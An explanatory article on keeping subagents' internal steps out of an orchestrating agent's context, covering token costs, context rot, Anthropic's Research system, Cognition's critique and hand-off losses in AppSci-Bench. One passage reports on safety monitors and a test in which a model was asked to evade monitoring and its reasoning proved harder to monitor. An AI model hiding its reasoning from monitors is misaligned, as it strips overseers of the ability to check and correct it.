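# Keeping subagents' internal steps out of the orchestrating agent's context

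## How a subagent's work is kept out of the orchestrator's context

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model requests actions, such as a web search, a file or a test run. Ordinary software carries out each request, and the model reads the result before making the next one. Developers often build systems from several such agents. One of them, the orchestrator, manages the overall task, assigns parts of it to subagents and writes the final answer. In a common arrangement, a subagent works alone on its part, perhaps through dozens of searches and some dead ends, then sends back one message, which is all the orchestrator reads of the subagent's work.

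Context isolation means keeping a subagent's internal steps out of the orchestrator's context. Engineers use it mainly because a long history makes a model slower and more expensive to run, and often less accurate. The drawback is that the orchestrator may not see mistakes the subagent made in those steps.

### The agent loop

A language model retains nothing between calls, so any earlier information about the task that is needed for the next output must be in the model's input text, called its context. Developers measure the length of a context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every model has a maximum length, called its context window.

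An agent is a loop built around this limitation. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes how the loop runs in a small Python framework. The program sends the user's message to the model. The model's response may contain tool calls, which are requests to run a function such as a search. The program runs the functions, sends the results back to the model, and repeats this until the model makes no further calls or the loop reaches a set limit. The last message is the answer.

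Tool results stay in the context because later steps may depend on them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, describe the same cycle as thought, action and observation, with each observation appended to the context. They add that when an observation contradicts what the model expected, the agent can use it in its next thought to correct its course without outside help. Results also stay because model providers' interfaces require each tool call in the history to have its matching result, as Roman and Roman explain, so a program that deletes a result but leaves the call gets an error.

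Much of this material soon stops being useful, but the basic loop keeps all of it. A search result that was essential three steps ago may now be irrelevant, yet it stays in the context in full, alongside conditions that the user set at the start and that still apply. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem on SWE-rebench, a set of software engineering tasks. Most of those tokens are presumably the same history, read again on every turn.

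### One delegation, step by step

Delegation also works through tool calls. LangChain, which publishes a widely used agent framework, documents a setup in which the orchestrator has one special tool that runs another agent. To delegate, the orchestrator calls this tool with a brief, the text that states the subtask. The framework creates a new context for the subagent and places the brief there as if a user had typed it. The subagent then runs its own loop. When it stops calling tools, the framework inserts its final message, the return, into the orchestrator's context as the result of the one tool call.

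The table below shows an invented example from the orchestrator's side and the subagent's. The orchestrator has to compare the opening years of five bridges and delegates the first bridge to a subagent.

| Step | Added to the orchestrator's context | Added to the subagent's context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call with the brief: "Find the year the Harl Street Bridge opened. Name a source." | Standing instructions and the brief |
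| 2 | Nothing | A search and its ten results |
| 3 | Nothing | A page about another bridge of the same name, and a note that it is the wrong one |
| 4 | Nothing | A failed attempt to load the town archive, then a retry that works |
| 5 | Nothing | The archive page, which gives 1911 |
| 6 | Nothing | A newspaper page, which gives 1912 |
| 7 | Tool result: "The bridge opened in 1911 (town archive)." | The same sentence, as the final message |

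The orchestrator's context contains only a call and a result, as it would after a single search. It leaves out the wrong bridge and the failed page load, which the orchestrator didn't need. It also leaves out the newspaper, which might have mattered.

The boundary is just as clear in code. *Multi-agent patterns*, a lesson for users of the Strands Agents toolkit, puts the subagent inside an ordinary function that takes a string, creates a new agent, runs it and returns a string. The lesson calls this "a function call, not a handoff". The orchestrator stays in charge throughout, and the next call starts a new subagent with no memory of the last.

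LangChain notes that a subagent may have exactly the same capabilities as the orchestrator, in which case the separate context is the main reason to use one. A subagent can also act as an orchestrator itself, seeing only what its own subagents return. The agent builder from the database company ClickHouse allows chains of up to five hops from the first agent, according to its *Subagents* documentation.

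The subagent also does not see the orchestrator's history unless a developer "forks" the orchestrator by copying that history into the subagent's context. This isolation applies only to text, so if a subagent overwrites a file, the file stays overwritten whether or not the subagent reports it.

### The token arithmetic

Suppose a task has 5 subtasks, each subtask takes 8 retrieval rounds (a search or page visit plus the model's reading of the result), and each round adds 3,000 tokens. A single agent that starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions runs all 40 rounds itself and ends with 125,000 tokens in its context. An orchestrator that starts with the same instructions but gives each subtask to a subagent, sending a 200-token brief and receiving a 1,500-token return each time, ends with 13,500.

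The difference in total reading is also large, because every call reads the whole context again. The single agent's first call reads 5,000 tokens, and each later call reads 3,000 more than the one before, up to 125,000 for the call that writes the answer. The 41 calls together read 2,665,000 tokens. In the delegated system, each subagent starts at 2,000 tokens, including its brief, and makes nine calls that together read 126,000, so five subagents read 630,000. The orchestrator, if it delegates one subtask after another, makes six calls and reads 55,500, which brings the delegated system's total to 685,500.

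Let *n* be the number of subtasks, *r* the number of rounds per subtask, and *a* the number of tokens each round adds. Let *S* be the starting length of the single agent or the orchestrator, *s* the starting length of a subagent, and *d* the combined length of one brief and one return.

| | Final length of the main context | Total input tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | S + nra | (nr + 1)S + a·nr(nr + 1)/2 |
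| Delegated | S + nd | (n + 1)S + d·n(n + 1)/2 + n[(r + 1)s + a·r(r + 1)/2] |

For long tasks, the terms containing *a* dominate. They grow roughly as *an*²*r*²/2 for the single agent and as *anr*²/2 for the delegated system, so splitting the work into *n* parts cuts the reading by a factor that approaches *n*. In the example, where *n* is 5, the factor is 3.9.

The delegated system reads fewer tokens than the single agent when each subtask takes eight rounds, but more when each takes only one (90,500 versus 75,000). This is why ClickHouse advises against using subagents for trivial calls.

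Caching also changes the comparison. Model providers can store the processing of text that a model has already read and charge a different rate when the same text comes again. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists $10 per million input tokens, with separate rates for cached text. Without a cache, the single agent's reading would cost about $27 at that price and the delegated system's about $7. If rereading were free, the delegated system would cost slightly more, because it would read 143,500 tokens of new text against the single agent's 125,000. The extra tokens arise because each subagent needs its own instructions and the orchestrator has to read what the subagents return. Real prices lie somewhere between these two cases. The calculation also assumes that both designs need the same 40 rounds, which is not what happens in deployed systems such as Anthropic's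 Research.

Caching does not change the length of the longest context, which is 125,000 tokens in one design and 26,000 in the other. Epoch AI reports in *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* that the wait for the first token of a reply grows with context length, at a nearly constant rate for two Claude models and at a rising rate for two versions of GPT-5.6. A longer context may also reduce accuracy.

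### Context rot

Context rot is the fall in a model's performance as its context grows longer. The standard early reference is *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from Chroma, a company that builds retrieval software. Chroma's researchers hid a sentence in a long text, asked 18 models a question about it, and lengthened the surrounding text without changing the question or the sentence. Performance fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence. The researchers then added distractors, such as the best writing tip from a college professor when the hidden sentence gave the best tip from a college classmate. One distractor lowered the scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew as the text got longer.

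Those models are now old, and the newest ones do much better on plain retrieval. OpenAI reports results on a test of whether a model can pick out one particular request among eight similar ones in a long conversation. By the company's own figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the standing problems of long contexts.

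Finding a sentence is easier than the work agents do, though. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models, none as recent as Astra, on questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All 26 were less accurate at 128,000 tokens, by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and most invented more facts about things not in the documents.

The measurement closest to a subagent's work comes from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four open-weight models on hard questions that require many searches. As the trajectories (the full sequences of outputs, tool calls and results) grew longer, the models more often gave up or offered a wrong answer that their own reasoning marked as doubtful, long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of such questions, 53.4% of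 Qwen3.5's runs and 58.2% of GLM-4.7's ended in one of these two ways. Because long trajectories might simply reflect harder questions, Xia and colleagues also compared trajectories of similar length and found that those with more failed attempts ended badly more often. Prompting GLM-4.7 to keep searching, with the old context left in place, lowered its rate of such endings only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

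This suggests that the content of the history matters at least as much as its length, and Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, offers a mechanism. A model weighs the parts of its context by "attention", and the share that falls on the relevant passage is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j)),

where s* is the score of the relevant passage and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Unrelated text has low scores and adds little to the sum. A few near-copies of the relevant passage can halve its share. Liu tested this with statements of the form "The secret code of the river is 4821". With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler around the statement, a small Qwen model still answered almost perfectly. When Liu filled the same space with statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy at 8,000 tokens and above fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. The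 models in this test had at most 3 billion parameters and the task was artificial, so the numbers do not transfer to large agents. But a search trajectory is full of rejected candidates and outdated figures, and these are just the kind of text that competes with the right answer. Isolation keeps them away from the orchestrator. It would not help with five returns that contradict one another, since those do reach the orchestrator.

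Two results suggest that a shorter context can make an agent perform worse. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with a window of 200,000 tokens and again with a window of a million. The agent scored higher with the larger window at every checkpoint, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, although it could keep notes in files with either window. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, used older and smaller models on synthetic tasks and found that success fell as the number of dependent steps rose, and fell faster when the program cut the history down. Delegation differs from cutting an agent's own history, because a subagent keeps its full history while it works. Still, both findings are a warning that old steps can contain something the agent needs later.

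Xia and colleagues also compared isolation with six ways of summarising or discarding parts of the history. With subagents, Qwen3.5's average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 54.4% to 64.9%, the best result of the seven methods. GLM-4.7 improved from 51.8% to 57.5%, the smallest gain of the seven. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' skill as agents, which is plausible because the orchestrator must decide for itself when to delegate and what to ask. Part of the improvement came from extra work. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 made 57 tool calls per question with subagents and 22 without. The results suggest that isolation helps a capable model search productively for longer, but not that every model would benefit as much.

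### Information hiding, and where the analogy breaks

Programmers hid work behind narrow interfaces long before language models existed. David Parnas's 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* compared two ways to divide a small indexing program. When the modules followed the order of processing, changing how the program stored its lines of text affected every module. When each module instead hid one design decision from the others, the same change affected only one. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Early agent frameworks applied a similar idea to language models. In AutoGen, from researchers at Microsoft and their collaborators, an agent could hold a "nested chat" with other agents and pass only a summary of it, by default the last message, to the outer conversation.

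The analogy with a software module explains why delegation appeals to engineers, but it misses an important difference: a subagent's answer comes with no guarantee comparable to a module's specification. If a sorting routine's specification guarantees a list in ascending order, a programmer can test the routine against it once, then rely on it and forget how it works. A subagent works from a brief in ordinary language, which it may misread, and its wrong answers look the same as its right ones. It could write "The bridge opened in 1911" after comparing three sources or after guessing, and the sentence would be the same.

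Xia and colleagues supply some evidence of how much can get lost here. In one of their sample endings, the agent answers "61-2073" after reasoning that it could not fully verify one of the clues. In another, it answers "61-2059" after reasoning that everything fits. A reader who receives only the answers cannot tell which one the agent doubted. When the researchers sampled several trajectories per question and chose an answer after dropping those that ended in surrender or doubt, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.9 points on average. The same models also gave confident wrong answers, particularly in short trajectories. But the steps behind an answer evidently carry information about whether it is correct, and an orchestrator gets that information only if the subagent includes it in what it returns.

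Zhu and colleagues point out that if a summary of an agent's own history drops a condition or misstates a result, later reasoning builds on the error with no signal that anything is wrong, and nobody can repair it once the original text is gone. A bad return from a subagent can also mislead an orchestrator without any signal, but the original text may survive elsewhere.

### Four possible readers

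Context isolation keeps a subagent's steps from the orchestrator, but whether those steps are saved, and for whom, is a separate design question. Others who might want to read them include the user or developer, the company that provides the model, and a monitor or auditor. The program that runs the loop has access to every tool call and result, so it can store them as a trace, a record for people or monitoring software, without showing them to the orchestrator. Roman and Roman's framework, for instance, can save an agent's entire conversation to a file.

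Developers do not always get such a record automatically. In LangChain's system, the usual command for inspecting an agent's state does not return the state of subagents that run inside tools, because the software cannot detect them in advance. A developer who needs that state has to connect the subagent in another way. The lesson from Strands Agents turns off the subagent's live output so that the user sees only the orchestrator's text, but the developer can still keep a record.

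The provider can read text that it withholds from its customers, because the model runs on its computers. Xia and colleagues left closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 out of their study because the providers usually encrypt the reasoning within a trajectory, which prevents outside researchers from analysing it. Willison mentions a test setup for GPT-6 Astra that carries "opaque reasoning state" from one request to the next, so the model can keep using earlier reasoning that the developer cannot read. This is the reverse of ordinary context isolation, where the developer may have steps that the orchestrator lacks.

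The developer, the provider or an outside body may run a monitor, and what it can read depends on who runs it. OpenAI states that it runs classifiers on models of Astra's class that check both reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. Such a monitor could catch a misstep that a subagent doesn't report to the orchestrator. An outside auditor who reviews the work later needs a stored record, but OpenAI offers eligible customers an option under which it retains no data, and the customer's own trace may then be the only record. Monitoring can be difficult even with full access. In tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps.

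## Search rounds inside subagents in Anthropic's Research system

Research, a feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude, searches the web, a user's Google Workspace and other connected sources, then writes a report with citations. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the feature worked in June 2025, when an orchestrator left most of the searching to subagents. The software blogger Simon Willison had doubted that such systems were worth the trouble, but he wrote in *Anthropic* (2025), a post about the article, that it had changed his mind.

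### From the query to the cited report

The orchestrator first works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context, because the system cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. Anthropic's engineers evidently expected the orchestrator's context to overflow at times, even with subagents doing most of the reading.

Next the orchestrator writes the briefs. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early briefs could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent explored the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The subagents could not coordinate, so those two could not tell that they were duplicating work.

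The orchestrator's instructions also set how many agents and tool calls to use. Finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison takes 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research takes more than 10 subagents. Anthropic added these rules because agents were bad at judging how much work a question needed. Some early versions started 50 subagents for a simple query.

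The orchestrator usually starts three to five subagents at once, and each makes several tool calls in parallel. When the results arrive, the subagent assesses their quality, looks for gaps and writes its next query. It is instructed to start with short, broad queries because agents otherwise tend to write long, specific ones that find little. All these search rounds stay in the subagent's context. In Anthropic's example about companies that make AI agents, the subagent returns a list of companies to the orchestrator.

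The orchestrator waits for all the subagents in a batch to finish, combines their results and decides whether it has enough information. If not, it can create more subagents or change its strategy. It cannot steer a subagent that is already running, so one that has misunderstood its task continues until it finishes. One slow subagent can also delay everything else.

Once the orchestrator has enough material, a separate citation agent searches the documents for the exact passages that the report's citations should point to. This second reading of the sources matters because the orchestrator may know a document only from a subagent's description. But the check comes late and looks only for passages that support the report's claims. In the invented example of the Harl Street Bridge, a citation agent could find the line in the town archive that supports 1911, but it would have no reason to look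 for the newspaper that gave 1912 if the subagent had left that out. Anthropic writes that this step ensures proper attribution of all claims, but does not explain what happens when the citation agent finds no support for one.

### Search as compression

Anthropic justifies the design by claiming that "the essence of search is compression". A search starts with far more text than anyone can use and ends with a short answer, so much of the work is deciding what to leave out. Each subagent does part of this in its own context and returns what remains. According to Anthropic's later guide for developers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often returns 1,000 to 2,000. If a subagent uses 30,000 tokens and returns 1,500, the orchestrator reads one token for every twenty the subagent used. Willison thought this was the main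 benefit, because a separate context window for each subtask lets the system process much more text than fits into one.

Anthropic also argues that separate subagents make the research less dependent on its early steps. In a single context, the first plausible find can influence every later query. A subagent that starts without the others' findings isn't affected by their wrong leads, but it also can't use their good ones until the orchestrator passes them on.

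When a subagent compresses its work, it loses information that the orchestrator cannot recover from what the subagent returns. The subagent has to choose what matters before it knows what the other subagents have found. Anthropic warns of a similar loss in compaction, which replaces an agent's history with a summary so that the agent can keep working.

An example in Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems* shows how what a subagent returns can leave out a detail the main agent needs. A customer-support agent diagnosing a technical fault has a subagent look up the order. The lookup produces more than 2,000 tokens, but the support agent receives only 50 to 100, which in the sample code contain the order's status and purchase date. These could settle a warranty question, but if the fault depends on which version of the product the customer bought, the support agent won't have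 that information.

The same guide recommends isolation for subtasks that produce more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, provided that there are clear criteria for what to extract. Research easily produces that much irrelevant text. Clear criteria are harder to define, since Anthropic's reason for using agents in research was that nobody can predict the necessary steps. The orchestrator can use a second round of subagents to find missing information, but only if it can tell from the earlier subagents' results that something is missing.

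### What the 90.2% gain supports

Anthropic found that a system with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. Both models date from 2025 and have long been surpassed by newer ones. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system with subagents found the correct answers by dividing the task among them, while the single agent failed after slow, sequential searches.

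Anthropic gave neither the two scores nor the number of questions. The 90.2% is most naturally read as a relative gain, which would mean the single agent scored at most about 53 on a scale that ends at 100. But the company later described a rise from 74.8% to 87.0% on another benchmark as a "12.2% improvement", so the figure could mean percentage points, in which case the single agent scored below 10. Either way, the single agent did badly, possibly because the questions suited delegation. Anthropic says the system is especially good at queries with many independent directions, but doesn't say how many of the test questions were of this kind.

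Anthropic's explanation for the gain is that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, three factors explained 95% of the variance in performance. Token use alone explained 80%, and the other two factors were the number of tool calls and the choice of model. This is a correlation, and Anthropic does not say which systems or settings it compared. It also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, so the benefit of a given number of tokens depends on the model.

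Nobody can tell from this comparison how much of the 90.2% gain came from keeping the search steps out of the orchestrator's context. Besides having separate contexts, the delegated system searched in parallel and almost certainly used more tokens. In Anthropic's general data, agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The delegated system also had a disadvantage, since its subagents ran on the smaller model.

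The effect of isolating contexts is also hard to separate in principle from the effect of using more tokens. An agent with a 200,000-token window eventually runs out of room, and separate contexts are one way to keep using tokens beyond that limit. A fairer test would give the single agent another way to continue.

### Results since 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on an internal benchmark of difficult searches. Working alone with search tools, Opus 4.5 scored 74.8%. As an orchestrator, it had no search tools, so everything it learned from the web came from what its subagents returned. It scored 87.0% with subagents running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, 85.4% with Sonnet 4.5 subagents, and 92.3% with Opus 4.5 subagents. The published results do not include token counts.

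In February 2026, Anthropic let a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent work for much longer, up to a total of 10 million tokens, by compacting its context whenever it reached 50,000 tokens. Delegation improved results far less over this stronger baseline.

| Orchestrator | Test | Gain from subagents | Single agent's token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Internal search benchmark | 10.6 to 17.5 points | Not stated |
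| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | BrowseComp | 2.8 points | 10 million |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | DeepSearchQA | 1.2 points | 3 or 10 million |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | BrowseComp | 2.8 points | 10 million |

Differences between the tests and the limited room for improvement near 100% seem to explain only part of the difference in gains. With Opus 4.5 subagents, delegation removed about 69% of the errors that Opus 4.5 made alone, while on BrowseComp it removed about 17% of Opus 4.6's errors. Most likely, much of the early advantage came from being able to keep searching, which a single agent can now do by summarising its own history. Even these comparisons don't use equal token budgets, because each subagent had its own token allowance.

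One BrowseComp result favours isolation, at least for older models. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did better when Anthropic raised the single agent's token limit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. If the older Opus 4 was like Sonnet 4.5 in this respect, extra tokens in one compacted context would have helped it little, and they may have been useful because they were used in separate contexts.

In the November test, the score also depended more on the orchestrator's model than on the subagents'. With the same Sonnet 4.5 subagents, the system scored 85.4% when Opus 4.5 was the orchestrator and 66.5% when Sonnet 4.5 was. Replacing Haiku subagents with Opus ones changed the score by only 5.3 points. An orchestrator that receives only what its subagents return has to write good briefs and reconcile answers that may conflict, and a stronger model apparently does this much better.

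The most recent results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. Each subagent still sees only its brief, as before, but the orchestrator keeps its own search tools and doesn't have to wait for a batch to finish. Agents can also message one another while they work, so they are less isolated than in the 2025 Research system. The highest score, 93.6%, came from a different design, in which a team of ten agents all saw the full task. The team beat the best single agent by 3.1 points and was 5.9 times as fast as the single agent with the 10-million-token budget, but it cost more. Anthropic used a pre-release configuration and calculated the speeds from token counts and tool times, so the figures are better for comparing designs than for judging the released model.

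### Why real systems use more tokens

Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. This seems to conflict with the earlier arithmetic, in which delegation cut the total reading to about a quarter.

The difference arises because the arithmetic gave both designs the same 40 rounds, while equivalent tasks share only the question and may take different numbers of rounds. Suppose the single agent answers after 10 rounds, but the orchestrator still sends out five subagents for eight rounds each. The single agent then reads 220,000 tokens, and the delegated system reads 3.1 times as many. If only new text counts, the figures are 35,000 and 143,500, a factor of 4.1. Anthropic does not say which way it counts, but both ratios fall within its range. With these numbers, the delegated system reads less only if the single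 agent would have needed about 20 rounds or more.

Real systems seem to search more when they delegate, as Qwen3.5 did in the tests by Xia and colleagues. Some of the extra searching finds things that a single agent would have missed, and some duplicates other work, as when the two subagents investigated the same supply chains.

The rest is overhead, which Anthropic says includes context copied into several agents, messages between them, and summaries written for each hand-off. In the arithmetic, this overhead was only 3,700 tokens per subtask, but real systems can need much more. In one experiment, Anthropic divided a software project among planner, implementer, tester and reviewer subagents, which used more tokens on coordination than on the work. It has also seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then find that a better prompt for a single agent did just as well.

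Running subagents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90% compared with Anthropic's earlier agents, which searched one step at a time. But a multi-agent system often takes longer than an ordinary single agent because it does so much more. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that multi-agent systems were worth their cost for valuable tasks with many independent parts. It thought most coding tasks had too few independent parts. In the same month, Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, argued against isolated subagents altogether.

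### Debugging steps the orchestrator never saw

Users complained that Research was "not finding obvious information", and Anthropic's engineers could not see why. A subagent might have written bad queries, chosen poor sources or run into a broken tool, and the engineers could not tell which from a report that was missing a fact. Adding full tracing to the production system let them find the causes and fix them systematically.

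During development, Anthropic had also rebuilt the system in a test environment, with the same prompts and tools, and watched the agents work step by step. Some agents kept searching after they had enough results, wrote needlessly long queries or picked the wrong tools. Human testers also noticed that early agents tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. An orchestrator would have had trouble catching this, because a subagent could return its results without mentioning the better sources it had passed over. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, which helped.

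Anthropic says it monitors the agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions but, to protect users' privacy, not the contents of individual conversations, so tracing does not mean that somebody reads every search. Such monitoring might reveal a subagent that made forty searches and returned nothing, but probably not one that copied the wrong year from a page.

### Files in place of repeated summaries

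A fact in a Research report may have been summarised twice, first by the subagent in its return and then by the orchestrator in the report. Anthropic compares this to a "game of telephone", in which a message changes a little each time someone passes it on. It advises letting subagents save certain results to a file or another outside store and return only a short reference. For example, a subagent could save a table of several hundred board members, and the finished report could include it without the orchestrator copying out the names. This preserves the details and keeps a long document out of the orchestrator's context. Anthropic recommends this method mainly for structured results such as code, reports and charts.

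The file still contains only what the subagent chose to write down. Like an ordinary return, it omits failed searches and rejected sources. An orchestrator that passes the file along unopened also knows less about the result than if it had read a summary, although it can open the file later to check.

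## Cognition's objection to isolated subagents and its revision in 2026

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published nearly the opposite advice the day before Anthropic's article about Research appeared. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, co-founder Walden Yan (2025) argued that a system that splits a task among subagents and then combines their results is too fragile for serious use. He wrote that a subagent knows too little about the task and that subagents working in parallel make incompatible choices. He partly changed his mind in April 2026.

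### The Flappy Bird example

Yan imagines a user who asks for a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. The orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes (the areas that register a collision), and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first subagent misunderstands its brief and produces something like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. Both briefs were accurate but incomplete, and the orchestrator has to build a game from two parts that don't fit together.

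Copying the user's request into each brief would probably help here, since a model is likely to know what Flappy Bird looks like. But Yan argues that real requests rarely stand alone. By the time an agent delegates, it may have exchanged many messages with the user, and it may have read files and run tools to decide how to divide the work. Any of those details can change what a subtask means. For example, if a user asks for a login page and mentions ten messages later that the company is about to abandon passwords, a subagent that receives only the original request will build a password form.

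Yan therefore wants agents to share full trajectories, not just individual messages, but he thinks even this is not enough. In his second version of the example, both subagents know everything the orchestrator knew, and the bird and the background still come out in different visual styles. Nobody specified a style, and neither subagent can see what the other is drawing, so each chooses its own. Yan's principle is that actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that acts on a brief settles questions the brief left open, and two agents working in parallel may settle the same question differently. In a later interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, he gives mismatched programming interfaces and duplicated code as further examples. A plan can settle only the questions that somebody anticipated.

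Cognition has seen such decisions pile up in its own code. In *The Age of Async Agents*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Yan describes experiments in which agents built whole products and merged their changes without review. This went well for about two weeks. By then, changing the colour of one button could mean finding ten different implementations of it. The agents were not necessarily subagents of one orchestrator, but uncoordinated choices caused them the same difficulty.

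Floyd argues in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that Yan's example has little to do with missing context. The bird, the pipes and the background are coupled, meaning that a choice about one limits the choices about the others, so separate agents will make conflicting choices however much history they share. This explains the second version of the example well, but not the first, where the subagents lacked information. It also explains why sharing history can't prevent every conflict between parallel agents, because the decisions they would need to share haven't been made when they start work.

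### What sharing everything costs

A single agent that does everything in order satisfies both of Yan's demands, as does a chain of subagents in which each one reads everything its predecessors did. In both cases, the context grows as it did for the single agent in the earlier arithmetic, and the system can't save time by working in parallel.

Giving parallel subagents a copy of the orchestrator's history is also expensive. Suppose the orchestrator has accumulated 60,000 tokens of conversation and file contents before it delegates to the five subagents in that example. Each subagent makes nine calls and rereads the history on every one, so together they read an extra 2.7 million tokens, more than four times what the five isolated subagents read in total. Caching lowers the price, and Yan says in the interview that Cognition designed its system around caching. But much of the copied history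 may be irrelevant to a given subagent's part and only add to context rot.

For tasks that outgrow the context window, Yan suggests using a separate model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition trained a small model for this. Yan warns that compression is hard to get right and that even a compressed history eventually fills the window. Like Anthropic's compaction, compression can also drop details that turn out to matter.

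Yan did allow for one kind of subagent. In June 2025, the subagents in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code usually answered questions rather than writing code, and they never worked in parallel with the orchestrator. Yan approved of this because it kept the orchestrator's history short. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* pointed out that Cognition and Anthropic agreed more than the titles of their posts suggested, since systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that mainly write. According to the interview, even subagents that only read may return contradictory answers, and the orchestrator then has to choose between them without having seen all the evidence.

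### Details that disappear between orchestrator and subagent

Yan supported his argument with examples rather than measurements. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured one part of the problem while testing how well language models build agents for businesses. In each of seven tasks, the model interviews a simulated business user, explores the company's data and tools, then writes and submits a program. The researchers test the program on cases the model has not seen.

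In their own setup, an orchestrator conducts the interview and a subagent writes the code. The subagent sees only what the orchestrator writes in two text fields, one for the task and one for context. Every call starts a new conversation, although files from earlier calls remain. The orchestrator's instructions require it to include relevant context but don't require it to copy anything word for word.

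Most of the information lost in such a hand-off is hard to count, because nobody knows exactly which parts of an interview the subagent needed. Srivastava and colleagues therefore chose a detail that is easy to check, the input and output field names that each program's interface contract requires. The orchestrator's standing instructions specify that the contents of an attached document arrive in a field called `file_data`, and a program that looks under any other name never finds the document. The orchestrator must get the output names from the business user.

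The researchers examined 292 builds by seven models. On the three tasks with attachments, they counted a failure if the code never referred to `file_data`. On the three tasks with enforced output fields, they counted a failure if the tests rejected at least half of the cases for breaking the contract. They then checked whether the missing name appeared in what the orchestrator had learned and in what it had written to its subagents.

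| Cause of the failure | Orchestrator had the name | Subagent received the name | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off loss | Yes | No | 29 |
| Elicitation gap | No | No | 19 |
| Implementation error | Yes | Yes, though sometimes too late | 6 |

Hand-off loss accounts for 29 of the 54 contract failures and affected about 10% of all builds. (The breakdown by model also lists two attachment failures in which the subagent had received the name. The total may therefore be 56, which would barely change the proportion.)

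In one of these builds, Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to write a program that checks commercial contracts against company policy. The orchestrator told its subagent that there would be optional files and that "the document text is whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that tried the field names `content`, `data` and `b64`. The finished program never read any of the documents it was meant to check, yet it scored 0.37 out of 1, so nobody would have known what was wrong from the score alone.

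The figure of 29 is a lower bound. If the orchestrator supplied a field name only after the subagent had written the code, Srivastava and colleagues counted an implementation error, even though the subagent had lacked the name when it needed it. The audit also covers only field names. An orchestrator can leave out a business rule or one of the user's answers too, and the resulting program may run but do its job badly. How often this happened is unknown, so the proportion of 29 in 54 applies to contract failures, not to poor results in general.

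These results support Yan's claim that briefs lose important information, but they also suggest a remedy that needs far less context than sharing full trajectories. All 29 losses concern the input field, whose name was in the orchestrator's standing instructions from the beginning, so copying one passage into every brief would have supplied it. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the specification as a file, which would do the same. None of the measured losses involved something the orchestrator had learned during the interview, which is where Yan thought copying the original task would fail. Such losses may well exist among the details that the audit could not check. A full trajectory would not have helped with the 19 elicitation gaps, because the name was not in it.

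The policy-checking task accounts for 24 of the 29 losses, perhaps because its task description has no section on the interface. In a task about customer calls, whose description mentions `file_data` again, only one build in 42 lost the name. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 attachment builds each. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it four times each, and GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two weakest models in the test, lost it eight times. On the policy-checking task, builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. Differences between models probably explain some of that gap, since the weaker ones lost the name more often and would have scored lower anyway.

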